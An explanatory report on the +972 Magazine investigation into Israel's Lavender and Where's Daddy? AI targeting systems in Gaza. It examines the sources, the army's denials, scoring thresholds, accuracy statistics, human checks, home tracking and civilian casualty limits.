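# The +972 Magazine reports on Lavender and Where's Daddy, Israel's AI targeting systems in Gaza

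## The April 2024 report, its sources and the army's denial

Lavender is a computer system that Israeli military intelligence has used in the Gaza Strip during the war that began in October 2023. The public first learned of it on 3 April 2024 from *‘Lavender’*, an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham (2024) based on interviews with six anonymous intelligence officers. They told Abraham that Lavender rates how likely each person in Gaza is to be a militant, and that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF, or "the army") bombed people based on those ratings. They said other programs, including one called Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a marked person came home. The army rejects most of this. It says Lavender is a database that helps analysts and that people choose every target.

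Abraham, who also co-directed the Oscar-winning documentary *No Other Land*, published the investigation in +972 Magazine, an independent nonprofit run by Palestinian and Israeli journalists, and in its Hebrew-language sister site, Local Call. In *+972 and Local Call*, a profile from the Global Investigative Journalism Network, he describes two kinds of source inside the security forces. Some believe they took part in crimes and want Israelis to know, while others talk freely because they see nothing wrong with what they did. Meron Rapoport, an editor at Local Call, told the network that news about the army has to pass a military censor and that journalists also censor themselves in advance.

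All six officers had served during the war and had first-hand involvement in using AI to generate targets, but not every detail comes from all six. Four of them gave Abraham the figure of 37,000 people marked, two described the number of civilian deaths the army would accept per strike, and some of the most quoted lines come from one person. Not all of them were hostile to the system. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said "It has proven itself" and trusted it over a grieving soldier. Critics and defenders describe much the same procedure, which makes the testimony better evidence than if all six had opposed the system, but every account reaches the reader through one journalist. The Guardian's story of the same day presented the same testimony, which +972 had shared with the newspaper, as Fortune (2024) noted.

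The sources described a process that began with Lavender, which compared surveillance data on most of Gaza's residents with data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and rated almost everyone from 1 to 100. People above a threshold became potential targets, and B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each, enough to confirm that the target was a man. Tracking programs then sent an alert when the target entered his home. Officers chose a munition, usually an unguided bomb for a low-ranking suspect, and compared an automated estimate of the civilians inside with the number of deaths the army allowed. The air force bombed the house, often at night and sometimes hours after the alert.

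Lavender is separate from The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), a system +972 and Local Call had covered in November 2023. The Gospel proposes as targets buildings and structures from which the army believes militants operate, while Lavender marks people. According to the officers, a family house could become a target because Lavender had marked a man who lived there, even if no military activity took place inside.

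### The policy change of October 2023

Abraham's account of Lavender starts with a change in whom the army was willing to kill at home. In earlier wars, his sources said, "human target" meant a senior military operative, whom the army's legal department allowed it to kill in his house even with civilians around. Because such strikes often killed the target's family too, the army marked these people very carefully. In a long procedure known as incrimination, an officer cross-checked the evidence that the man was a senior member of Hamas's military wing, found his address and contact details, and established in real time that he was home. With a few dozen names on the list, staff could do this by hand.

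On 7 October 2023 Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted 240. According to the officers, the army then decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a human target, regardless of rank. The list grew from dozens of people to tens of thousands, many of them unknown to the army because, B. said, Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war. Officers could not identify so many targets by hand. About two weeks into the war, the sources said, the army approved the wholesale use of Lavender's lists, which it had previously used only as an aid.

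Interest in such a machine predated the war. In 2021 an author using the pen name "Brigadier General Y.S." published the book *The Human-Machine Team*, which describes human staff as a "bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. Abraham identified the author as the commander of Unit 8200, the military intelligence unit for electronic surveillance and data analysis.

The officers disagree about how long the new policy lasted. One, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two, and that the army stopped mainly to save munitions. Another said the home-tracking lists did not grow to include everyone Lavender had marked until some weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. They may reflect what each man could see from his own post, and they are a reason not to treat the six officers' testimony as a single account.

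The army replied that members of an organized armed group are lawful targets and that its policy on this "did not change during the course of the war." This can be true even if the officers are right. Foot soldiers may have been lawful targets in earlier wars too, but the officers say that in this war the army began attacking them in their houses. One officer, A., agreed that killing a Hamas soldier is "clearly permitted" but objected to the number of civilians the army would kill along with him.

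### What the army denied

The army responded the same evening, according to The Washington Times (2024). The fullest version of its first denial is the statement the IDF sent to the Guardian and posted on its own website.

In that text the army described Lavender, the "system" the newspaper had asked about, as "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources," and added that it was not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. The officers had complained that the army bombed people on Lavender's lists without confirming that they were operatives, so the army's second point denied something they had not quite alleged.

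The army also denied using AI to identify militants or to predict "whether a person is a terrorist." This directly contradicts the officers' account, in which Lavender's whole function was to make that prediction.

On human checks, the army wrote that under its directives analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that a target meets the legal definitions and the army's own further restrictions. This statement describes rules, which analysts could have ignored, but the officers said that the brief check that a target was male was itself the protocol for junior suspects, and that superiors had approved it. Either the directives the army cites did not govern this work in the first weeks of the war, or the officers misdescribed their instructions. The text of the directives in force at the time would do much to settle which.

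Finally, the army rejected "any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes." Abraham had reported thousands of deaths. But he had also quoted an officer who said that tens of thousands of marked people were eventually added to the home-tracking programs, so the denial does address an allegation he published.

The army's spokesperson had worded the denial somewhat differently to +972 and Local Call. There, too, the army denied using AI to incriminate people, but it described the tools as "auxiliary tools that assist officers in the process of incrimination" and said an independent examination by an analyst was required in any case. Both versions leave the decision to a person, but the army concedes more about the software in the statement to +972, since a tool that assists in incrimination has some bearing on who counts as a militant, whereas a database that cross-references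 files need not. The difference is not enormous, because in the Guardian text the army also calls its information systems tools for identifying targets. Still, nothing Abraham quotes from the statement to +972 includes the flat denial of prediction.

The army never disowned Lavender. UPI (2024) reported that on 7 April army spokesman Nadav Shoshani defended its use in collecting and analyzing information about suspected Hamas targets. In June the IDF (2024) published a longer paper on its data technologies, which it last updated on 19 October 2026. The paper describes The Gospel as software that suggests physical objects for an analyst to investigate, and Lavender as a "general-purpose database" that organizes and connects data points about operatives in Gaza. According to the paper, being in the database is not enough to make a person a target. An analyst must identify him, an authorized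 intelligence officer must approve, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The paper does not mention scores or thresholds.

### The "Col. Yoav" lecture

Scores and thresholds do appear in a prewar lecture by an Israeli officer. In 2023 the commander of Unit 8200's data science and AI center, introduced only as "Col. Yoav," spoke at Tel Aviv University's AI Week. According to Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander*, he described one of the unit's most significant tools as a system that can "locate dangerous people" when given a list of people already incriminated. He said it did in seconds what had once taken hundreds of investigators weeks. The Jerusalem Post quoted his description of the method: start from known groups, calculate their circle of personal connections, calculate relevant features, and rank. He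 credited the unit's tools with 200 new targets during the May 2021 fighting, including commanders of Hamas missile units.

Abraham later obtained footage and slides. The slides show a machine that takes in data about existing Hamas operatives, learns their features and rates other Palestinians by how similar they are to those operatives. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," Yoav told the audience. He also stressed that "people of flesh and blood take the decisions."

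Yoav's remarks are the strongest evidence against the army's denial of prediction, because they do not depend on Abraham's anonymous sources. He was a serving commander speaking to an audience, and Israeli media reported what he said more than a year before the controversy. Rating people by their likeness to known militants is, in the ordinary sense, predicting whether they are militants. The army could answer that the ranking only offers suggestions and an analyst makes the identification, or that the tool Yoav described is not Lavender. Abraham does not quote him using that name, and writes only that he hinted at machines of this kind. Either answer would make the April 2024 denial seem much narrower than its wording.

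The lecture does not, however, support the officers' account of what happened after October 2023. Yoav was describing 200 targets in a short operation, with people making the decisions. The dispute is about whether people still exercised that judgment when the list grew to tens of thousands. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the London defense think tank RUSI, points out that outsiders cannot fully judge +972's claims without full access to the army's systems.

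### *NAZA* and its critics

Abraham and Rachel Szor presented more testimony in *NAZA*, which premiered at the Venice Film Festival in September 2026. The title is the army's shorthand for collateral damage. In +972 Magazine's *‘NAZA’* (2026), the directors write that they interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, over three years, at night on Tel Aviv rooftops. The Guardian co-produced the film, and the filmmakers digitally altered faces and voices, as Screen Daily reported. According to The Jerusalem Post's *'NAZA' documentary premieres in Venice with Gaza war claims*, officers in the film describe an AI-assisted system that found targets using data from thousands of hacked phones.

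The film has 24 witnesses, compared with six in the April 2024 report, but it is not fully independent confirmation of that report. The same journalist found and questioned the people in both. The directors also say that they published some of the testimony almost immediately in +972, Local Call and the Guardian, and they do not say how many of the six are among the 24.

The army rejected the film at once. In its first statement, on 11 September, the IDF objected that nobody could verify whether the interviewees had served at all, and repeated that only human personnel select and approve strikes. Ynet's *IDF rejects NAZA claim it approved Gaza strike risking 500 civilian deaths* (2026) reports that three days later the army called "completely false" one interviewee's claim that it had approved a strike expected to kill up to 500 civilians. In i24NEWS's *IDF Spokesperson rejects allegations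 in 'NAZA' film, calls for full screening* (2026), the spokesman Effie Defrin dismissed the allegations as "false and distorted" and asked the directors for a full screening. Army officials had not yet seen the film, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage* (2026). The same article reports that the culture minister, Miki Zohar, accused the directors of treason, and that the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, promised to examine legal action against those involved. Such threats do not refute the witnesses, and they help explain why none will give a name.

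The army gave a more specific reply on 1 October. According to *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (Ben Kimon, 2026), it said that AI had "never independently selected targets to strike" and that Lavender is not a database of targets approved for attack. It also argued that the interviewees usually knew only the early intelligence stages and were guessing about the rest.

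Mark Zlochin (2026) develops that argument in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, an article in the Jewish Chronicle, a British newspaper. He points out that intelligence officers do not order airstrikes, and that their work feeds into planning, legal review and a commander's decision. He accuses the film of presenting early estimates of civilian harm as decisions to kill, and adds that such estimates are standard in Western armies and exist to reduce casualties. The Guardian had already replied to the army that the participants included people involved in operations and in final authorization. Zlochin responds that the Guardian kept calling them intelligence officers in its own coverage, and that the directors say most of them were.

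His objection is strong against testimony about why commanders approved particular strikes or what the army as a whole intended. It is much weaker against the claims about Lavender, because examining the intelligence on a marked man before accepting him as a target is intelligence work, which Zlochin and the army agree these witnesses knew.

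## How Lavender scored people and how its results were checked

Lavender used surveillance data. RUSI describes Israel's intelligence network in Gaza as one of the densest in any modern conflict zone, and militants there have no effective air defenses, so aircraft can watch the territory almost continuously. According to Abraham's sources, the ratings from 1 to 100 drew on information about most of the Strip's 2.3 million residents.

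### From surveillance data to a list

The officers described a common form of machine learning, much like the one in Col. Yoav's slides. Lavender learned which characteristics ("features") known operatives shared, and gave high ratings to other people who had several of them.

*The Human-Machine Team*, the 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, gives the best-known examples of features, though it does not name Lavender. It contains a short guide to building a "target machine." The commander lists features that could raise a person's rating, including being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing cell phones every few months and changing addresses often. He wrote that people would choose the features at first and that the machine would find others on its own over time. He expected such machines to produce tens of thousands of targets, with humans still deciding whether to attack.

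The book shows only what one commander wanted to build. The Washington Post published better evidence about Lavender in December 2024. *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), which the NZ Herald republished, drew on interviews with more than a dozen people. Three people familiar with the army's systems said that Lavender, developed in 2020, scores how likely a person is to belong to a militant group. They said the score could rise if the person shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often switched addresses and phone numbers, or was named in Hamas files. Many of Dwoskin's sources are anonymous, so some may also have spoken to Abraham. Even so, a second newsroom heard the same description of Lavender, which the army says does not predict who is a militant.

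Some of these features are much weaker evidence of militancy during a war than before one. "In war, Palestinians change phones all the time," one officer told Abraham, and the bombing drove most of Gaza's people from their homes. If Lavender had learned in quieter years that militants often move and change numbers, many civilians would have fit that pattern during the war. Neither article reports whether the army adjusted for this.

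The threshold determined which ratings were high enough for a person to be marked, and B. said the army moved it. On days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold," he said, because superiors were shouting for more. A lower threshold marks more people. B. said the number marked changed all the time, depending on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is." The peak of 37,000 is therefore a poor estimate of how many militants Gaza had.

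### Where the errors came from

One source of error was the training data. A man who had worked with the military data science team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. They applied it to employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, including civil defense workers, who do rescue and emergency work. He did not consider these people militants. He was more worried that if the software learned to treat a rescue worker's pattern of calls as typical of an operative, it would give high ratings to other civilians who communicate in the same way, even those with no connection to the ministry.

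A low threshold made this worse. When the army defined an operative more broadly, B. said, Lavender started marking civil defense personnel and police officers, who helped the Hamas government but did not really endanger soldiers. Another officer doubted that the category had clear boundaries, and asked whether it should include a man who helps Hamas without a salary, or one who left the organization years ago. Lavender also marked some minors, according to one source, who said that operatives are normally over 17 "but that was not a condition."

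Other errors were cases of mistaken identity. The officers said Lavender sometimes flagged residents who had the same name and nickname as an operative, or who used a phone that had once belonged to one. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes happened because an operative had given his phone to another man, such as a son or an older brother.

### What "90 percent accuracy" meant

The army trusted the lists mainly because of a manual check. Before the army approved their wholesale use, the officers said, intelligence staff reviewed a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and found the system 90 percent accurate in identifying affiliation with Hamas.

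The 90 percent figure measures precision, the share of the people marked by a system who are correctly marked, because the staff who did the checking looked only at people already on the list. Their sample cannot show how many militants Lavender missed. The figure also cannot mean that Lavender was right about 90 of every 100 people it rated. Suppose that 30,000 of Gaza's 2.3 million people were militants, and that the system was wrong about 10 percent of them and 10 percent of everyone else. It would mark 27,000 militants and 227,000 other people, so only 11 percent of those on the list would be militants. The list would also have 254,000 names, while the officers reported 37,000 at most.

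At 90 percent precision, a list of 37,000 potential bombing targets would contain about 33,300 militants and 3,700 people marked by mistake. Gaza would then need to have at least 33,300 militants, somewhat more than the 30,000 assumed above. Even with that many mistakes, Lavender would have wrongly marked only about one in 600 of everyone else, which is impressive for a classifier.

The sample also leaves some statistical uncertainty. Abraham's sources did not give its exact size, but if it was a random sample of 300, the 95 percent margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points either way. That would put the number of errors among 37,000 people between roughly 2,400 and 5,000.

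The staff's definition of a correct result may matter more than the size of the sample. By Abraham's description, they checked for affiliation with Hamas, but B. took the remaining 10 percent to be people outside its military wing, and a person can be affiliated with Hamas without belonging to that wing. If the checkers used the term "operative" as loosely as the training team reportedly did, they would have counted a civil defense worker as a correct identification. They also compared Lavender's output with intelligence files, which could contain the same misattributed phone that had caused the software's error.

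The threshold also changed over time. People just above a lower threshold look less like known militants than people near the top of the scale, so precision should fall as the list grows. Suppose, for illustration, that the army found 90 percent precision in a list of 20,000 and then lowered the threshold to add 17,000 people, of whom 70 percent were militants. The longer list would contain 18,000 plus 11,900 militants, or 81 percent, with 7,100 errors. Nobody has said which threshold applied when the army drew its sample, or whether it drew another after lowering the threshold. The 90 percent figure comes from a sample of one list at one time, but the common calculation of 3,700 errors applies it to the longest list the system ever produced.

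### The human check

According to the officers, the only human check on Lavender's choice of junior suspects was the 20-second confirmation that the target was male. The reasoning was that the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. B. said he did dozens of these checks a day, and that it does not take long to tell a man's voice from a woman's. If the target was a man, the army could bomb him, subject to the separate estimate of civilian deaths.

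This check could catch the error when a militant had given his phone to his wife. If Lavender had misidentified adults in Gaza at random, the check would have caught about half of the errors. But it could not catch the error when the person was a brother who had borrowed the phone, a man with the same name, a policeman or a male rescue worker. According to B., the most common error was targeting a man who had someone else's phone.

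Dwoskin's sources describe more varied practice. Before the war, a Lavender prediction needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to validate it, and two people told her that the army cut this to one when the war began. Analysts took from three minutes to five hours to vet recommendations from Lavender and The Gospel. One soldier said that poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions. Another person said that cutting "the work in half" at the beginning of the war seemed acceptable in wartime, but that "then they sometimes cut all the work." At certain times, this person said, the only requirement was that the target be male.

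According to the soldier, the army also used facial recognition to compare real-time photos of people in their homes with images of Hamas members in the Lavender database. The matches appeared accurate, but some soldiers worried that nobody had confirmed the people in the photos were still active members, which a correct match cannot show.

Senior commanders would have struggled to notice any of this. Analysts could click through to the information behind a prediction, but the reports commanders received did not say whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources. "Everything was treated as the same," a former senior official told Dwoskin. The army told her that an officer has to sign off on any recommendation and that its tools had, if anything, made the process more accurate. The sign-off requirement is compatible with B.'s account, since he was an officer who signed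 off on recommendations.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites Dwoskin's article in suggesting that the early reports of checks lasting seconds were "likely incorrect." That goes further than the article, which shows that B.'s 20 seconds was not the rule everywhere but also contains a separate report of the male-only check.

A short check is appealing because it saves so much time. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 checks take about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts for one person. At five hours each, they take 185,000 hours. Dwoskin reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the army's "target factory" around the clock in the early days. Each of them would have needed about 617 hours to do a share of the five-hour checks, or eleven weeks of eight-hour days without a day off, even if they did nothing else. On these rough numbers, the army could have examined everyone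 on the list properly, but not in the first weeks of the war.

### Automation bias and orders

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when there is reason to doubt it. It is an obvious explanation for the officers' conduct, and legal and ethical writers on military AI often assume it occurs. The experimental evidence is more mixed, partly because people also show algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good advice when it comes from a machine.

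*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), an early large study, tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave an answer, usually received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst, and could then change their answer. With AI advice, the probability of switching was 20 percent among people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 percent among those with a moderate amount, and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024) used simulated decisions about lethal force and AI advice that was in fact random. The advice reduced accuracy by about 20 percent in both experiments. However, participants were more reluctant to change their minds about someone they had identified as a civilian ally than about one they had identified as an enemy, which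 suggests that bad advice may be less persuasive when it favors killing.

More recent work has tested soldiers and future officers. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier study. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could see the right answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and civilians in 9 percent, counting trials where the advice was right. For only the trials where the advice was wrong, the researchers estimated rates of 8.3 and 18.2 percent after adjusting for differences between the groups. It made little difference to the cadets whether the adviser was a human or a machine, but they switched their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested. Lavender's users had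 similarly heard that it was 90 percent accurate in a sample check.

The experiment closest to Lavender is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), the legal scholar Shereshevsky describes what appears to be the same study, which he conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from an AI system, and more detailed information closed the gap. The researchers found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

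These results do not refute B. The participants knew researchers were studying them, judged only simulated strikes, and had not spent weeks using a machine that usually seemed right. If anything, the Israeli experiment makes automation bias a less likely explanation for what the officers described. If Israeli soldiers tend to hesitate over a machine's advice when the choice is theirs, something else probably made them accept it wholesale in October 2023.

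The officers told Abraham that the army essentially asked them to treat Lavender's decision as an order, with no requirement to find out why the machine had made it or to look at the raw intelligence. B. said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval." He was following a protocol that did not call for checking, which is different from automation bias, where a person trusts the machine too much to check it. Kahn and colleagues draw the same distinction in general terms, arguing that if procedures instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the upper ranks and not with a biased operator. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) likewise argues that doctrine and command climate decide whether an army treats judgment as an obligation or as "friction to be minimized."

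Automation bias may still have shaped the protocol. B. said his colleagues checked the machine's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be "getting it right" most of the time. This fits earlier research, cited by Kahn and colleagues, which found that people make more automation errors with a consistently accurate machine than with an erratic one. But the officers mostly describe a deliberate tradeoff that accepted some mistakes. "Mistakes were treated statistically," one said. Better training or a more informative screen might help an operator who trusts the machine too much, but would do little for one ordered to approve every man on the list.

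Some of the officers defended accepting errors to save time. One told Abraham that an analyst's time was worth spending on a senior commander but not on a junior militant, and that in war one has to accept that the machine will sometimes cause attacks on the wrong people, and "live with it." B. said that everyone around him had lost people on 7 October, whereas "The machine did it coldly." He has a point that it is dangerous for grieving soldiers to choose targets. According to a reader's summary posted under Schneier's article, participants in *Black Box Warfare* who felt more vengeful toward the adversary approved more strikes. But people chose Lavender's threshold, and B. himself said they lowered it under pressure from superiors who were shouting for targets.

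B.'s defense also depends on how often human analysts were wrong, which none of the officers said. Even if Lavender was more accurate than the analysts, it could still have made more mistakes because it marked far more people. For example, analysts who marked 500 people by hand with 80 percent accuracy would have made 100 mistakes, while a machine that marked 37,000 with 90 percent accuracy would have made 3,700.

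## How marked people were tracked to their homes and bombed

Once an officer had accepted a man as a target, the army had to find him. Abraham's sources said this was easy to automate because surveillance systems could link everyone in Gaza to a private house. Several programs, of which Abraham names only Where's Daddy?, tracked thousands of people at once and alerted a targeting officer when one of them went home. The officer then marked the house for bombing.

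### Where's Daddy? and the choice of the home

Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) reports that the organization confirmed the Israeli military uses a tool with this function, but could not confirm any other technical details. Relying on media reports, the organization describes Where's Daddy? as tracking the location of mobile phones. It warns that neither cell tower data nor a phone's GPS is accurate enough by itself for a precision attack. If the program did follow phones, it could not have caught Lavender's most common error, because it would have sent the alert when the man who now had the militant's phone got home. B. said such a person "will be bombed in his house with his family."

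In the first two weeks of the war, the sources said, officers entered several thousand people into the tracking programs: members of the Nukhba (Hamas's special forces), Hamas's anti-tank operatives and anyone who had entered Israel on 7 October. They added many more later. One source called the method "broad hunting" and said "you copy-paste from the lists that the target system produces."

Another source said that one day, "totally of my own accord," he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system because the number of attacks had fallen. He mentioned no new intelligence about any of them. The group was equal in size to about 3 percent of the 37,000 people Lavender marked at its peak. He said relatively low-ranking officers could make such decisions, and that in retrospect this one seemed serious. His account is compatible with the army's position that an operational commander approves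 every strike, because a commander can approve strikes without having chosen which men to track.

The officers said the army attacked people at home because that was the easiest place to find them. A fighter on duty may be in a tunnel or on the move, but his address is on file and he will probably return to it. One of them, A., said the army bombed operatives in their homes "without hesitation, as a first option."

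The army told +972 and Local Call that Hamas puts its fighters and military assets among civilians and uses civilians as human shields. All six officers agreed to some extent, saying that Hamas runs tunnels under hospitals and schools and that militants travel in ambulances. But several said this was different from the home strikes, in which the army chose to wait until a suspect was in a house with no military activity. Hamas's tactics can explain why civilians die when the army attacks a rocket launcher beside a school, but not why the army would attack an off-duty fighter when he is with his children.

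A. said that if a house contains one operative and ten civilians, the civilians will usually be women and children, so "most of the people you killed were women and children."

Casualty records fit this description. Abraham cites UN figures showing that 6,120 of the people killed in the first month, more than half the total, came from just 1,340 families. The *Thematic Report* (2024) from OHCHR, the UN human rights office, describes entire families dying together, many of them at home, and cites a Gaza health ministry count of more than 3,129 families killed or injured together by 3 May 2024. These figures do not show how often the army picked a house because Lavender had marked someone who lived there.

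### Unguided bombs for junior operatives

Three officers told Abraham that the army killed junior operatives only with unguided ("dumb") bombs, to save more expensive weapons. "You don't want to waste expensive bombs on unimportant people," said C., who also mentioned a shortage. One source said this spared some suspects who lived in high-rises. Killing them there would have required a costly "floor bomb," which does less damage to the rest of the building, and the army did not want to use one on a junior operative. If a suspect lived in a building with only a few floors, the army could destroy the whole building.

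ABC News' *Amid outcry over civilian casualties in Gaza* reports that 40 to 45 percent of the air-to-ground munitions Israel had used in Gaza were unguided and the rest were precision-guided, according to a US intelligence assessment that an American official confirmed. The overall share does not show which munitions the army used against junior operatives. In PBS News Hour's *Military experts discuss Israel's use of unguided bombs* (2023), broadcast four months before Abraham's report, an army spokesman said the choice of munition depended on the target, the operational need and the effort to reduce harm to civilians. C. instead attributed the choice to the bomb's price and the target's low rank.

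Two American experts disagreed about the practice on the same program. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting chief, said a guided bomb typically lands within about three meters of its target, while an unguided one can miss by 100 feet. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, replied that a modern aircraft can deliver an unguided bomb accurately. He added that "a very good source" had told him Israel used such bombs only after clearing an area. The three officers' firsthand testimony contradicts this secondhand claim.

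Bomb accuracy matters less here than the debate suggests. An accurate bomb may spare the neighbors, but C. said these attacks meant "literally destroying the whole house on top of its occupants," and a guided bomb of the same size would have killed the same family. To spare some of them, the army would have needed a smaller weapon or a different time and place.

### Civilian casualty limits

Before approving a strike, officers compared the number of civilians they expected to kill with the army's "collateral damage degree," which Abraham defines in PBS's *Israel targets infrastructure in Gaza to ramp up civilian pressure on Hamas* as the number of civilians the army allows soldiers to kill in a strike. One of his sources said the army allowed up to 20 civilian deaths for a junior operative in the first weeks of the war, and another said up to 15. They said the army had previously allowed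 no civilian deaths when attacking low-ranking militants.

B. said the limit was 15 in the first week, but that officers "didn't really count people" then because they could not tell who was home. The limit then dropped to five, which B. said "made it really difficult for us to attack" because they could not bomb a house when the whole family was there. The army later raised it again. B.'s complaint suggests that a low limit prevented some strikes.

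The officers reported much higher limits for commanders. B. said that when the army bombed the commander of Hamas's Shuja'iya Battalion on 2 December 2023, "we knew that we would kill over 100 civilians." Another source said the army authorized killing about 300 civilians in the 17 October strike on Ayman Nofal, who led Hamas's Central Gaza Brigade, in the Bureij refugee camp. The army had only an imprecise location for him. A resident told Abraham that the strike destroyed 16 to 18 houses, and recalled about 50 bodies and 200 wounded on the first day. The search for victims went on for five days, so the final death toll may have been much higher than the number he recalled.

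The limit of 15 or 20 civilian deaths per marked person was a maximum, so multiplying it by the 37,000 people marked does not estimate the death toll. The result would be 555,000 or 740,000 civilian deaths, a quarter to a third of Gaza's population. Gaza's health ministry counted about 15,000 deaths in total, including combatants, in the first six weeks of the war. The multiplication gives too high a figure because the army did not bomb everyone on the list and many houses contained fewer civilians than the limit allowed. But the limit applied to the number of deaths officers expected, so a strike could kill more civilians than the limit if the estimate was too low.

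Abraham compares this with the rules described by General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in the US-led campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. Gersten told a defense magazine in 2021 that the American equivalent, the "non-combatant casualty value," would be 30 for Osama bin Laden and "typically zero" for a low-level commander. He had needed special permission from the head of US Central Command for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians. A. said Israeli officers could bomb an ordinary Hamas soldier along with 20 civilians "even without special permission." Gersten was describing rules, not how many civilians American strikes killed, but the two sets of rules differ greatly.

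The IDF says its procedures require officers to weigh the expected military advantage against the harm to civilians in each strike, "and not categorically." According to Abraham's sources, the army applied the limits to all suspected junior operatives. A limit would be compatible with the IDF's stated procedures if it only determined who could approve a strike and an officer still had to judge each case below it, but the sources said nobody made those judgments.

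### Estimating who was inside

In earlier wars, intelligence staff spent a lot of time finding out how many people were in a house before the army bombed it. After 7 October, the officers said, software largely replaced this work. It used the size of the building and a list of its residents to estimate how many people had lived there before the war, then multiplied that number by the share of the neighborhood's population thought to remain.

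If ten people had lived in a house and the army thought half the neighborhood had left, the program estimated that five remained. But if all ten had stayed and taken in two displaced families of six, there would be 22 people inside. An officer with a limit of 20 could approve the strike because the estimate was five, and even the strictest limit B. mentioned would have allowed it. One source said the army once bombed a house "without knowing that there were several families inside, hiding together."

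The method's errors would not cancel out in the houses the army bombed, though some might across a whole neighborhood, where the method could also count people in empty houses. Families tend to leave together, so an alert that a man has come home is evidence that his family has stayed. If half the families in an area left, a house where ten people had lived would contain either ten people or none, and the tracking program would pick out the ones with ten. The neighborhood average of five would then undercount the civilians in almost every strike.

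The neighborhood figures were also rough. In October 2023 Israeli officers showed journalists a map that divided Gaza into 620 blocks, averaging about 3,700 people each, and used phone data to color each block by how many residents had left. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found data for the same number of blocks in the source code of the army's evacuation website, apparently published by mistake. The population figures matched a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch could not confirm what the army used the data for, but the data resembled press descriptions of the monitoring system.

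A Washington Post investigation by Dwoskin found similar problems. Misbar's *Investigation Uncovers Decade-Long Use of Israel's Secretive AI System in Gaza Attacks* (2025) recounts that the army told soldiers to use a program to estimate civilian casualties for a campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The program estimated how many people were in a district from the phones connected to a nearby cell tower, then divided that number by the district's estimated population. If the result was 25 percent or less, the program showed a green light and analysts could pass the building to a commander, who decided whether to bomb it. The calculation left out people whose phones were dead and children without phones.

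These omissions alone could make a full district look nearly empty. Before the war, Gaza had about 1.04 million active mobile subscriptions for 2.3 million people, or 45 for every 100. If the program counted one person per phone, a district where nobody had left would register as 45 percent occupied even with every phone on. If 45 percent of those phones then lost power, the figure would fall to 25 percent and the light would turn green. Israel had cut the power lines to Gaza, and its only power station had stopped for lack of fuel.

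According to The Jerusalem Post, two people told the Post that some of the army's estimates used image recognition on drone footage as well as phone data. Footage could show people on a street or a roof, but it would be less useful for counting a family asleep indoors.

### Hours between the alert and the bomb

Even a correct alert could be out of date by the time the bomb fell. One source described a target who was at home at 8 p.m. The air force bombed the house at 3 a.m., and the army then discovered that he had since moved to another house with his family. Two other families with children were in the bombed building. The source said this case affected him and made him want to be interviewed.

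Three sources said they had witnessed a strike on a family home where the target turned out to be absent. One said officers sometimes checked again before an attack, but at other times reasoned that the man had been there "in the last few hours, so you can just bomb." B. recalled that the air force would come at 5 a.m. and bomb "all the houses that we had marked," which suggests that some of the delay between marking and bombing came from holding targets for a single round of strikes. Checking the tracking data again just before the attack might have prevented some of these mistakes.

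The officers also said that the army stopped checking the results of strikes on junior operatives. In previous wars it had carried out a bomb damage assessment after killing a human target, which included listening to relatives' phone calls to learn who had died. In this war, the sources said, officers did not know how many civilians a strike on a junior operative had killed, or even whether the operative was dead. The army therefore lost its best chance to find out whether Lavender, the tracking programs and the occupancy estimates were working, and to correct later estimates if earlier ones had been too low.

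### The New York Times investigation

On 26 December 2024 The New York Times published an investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, including more than 25 who had helped select and vet targets. According to Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*, the newspaper found that immediately after the 7 October attack the army authorized mid-ranking officers to order strikes that endangered up to 20 civilians. This order let the army attack rank-and-file militants at home among relatives and neighbors, not only when they were alone outside. The army also removed a daily limit on the total number of civilians its strikes could endanger.

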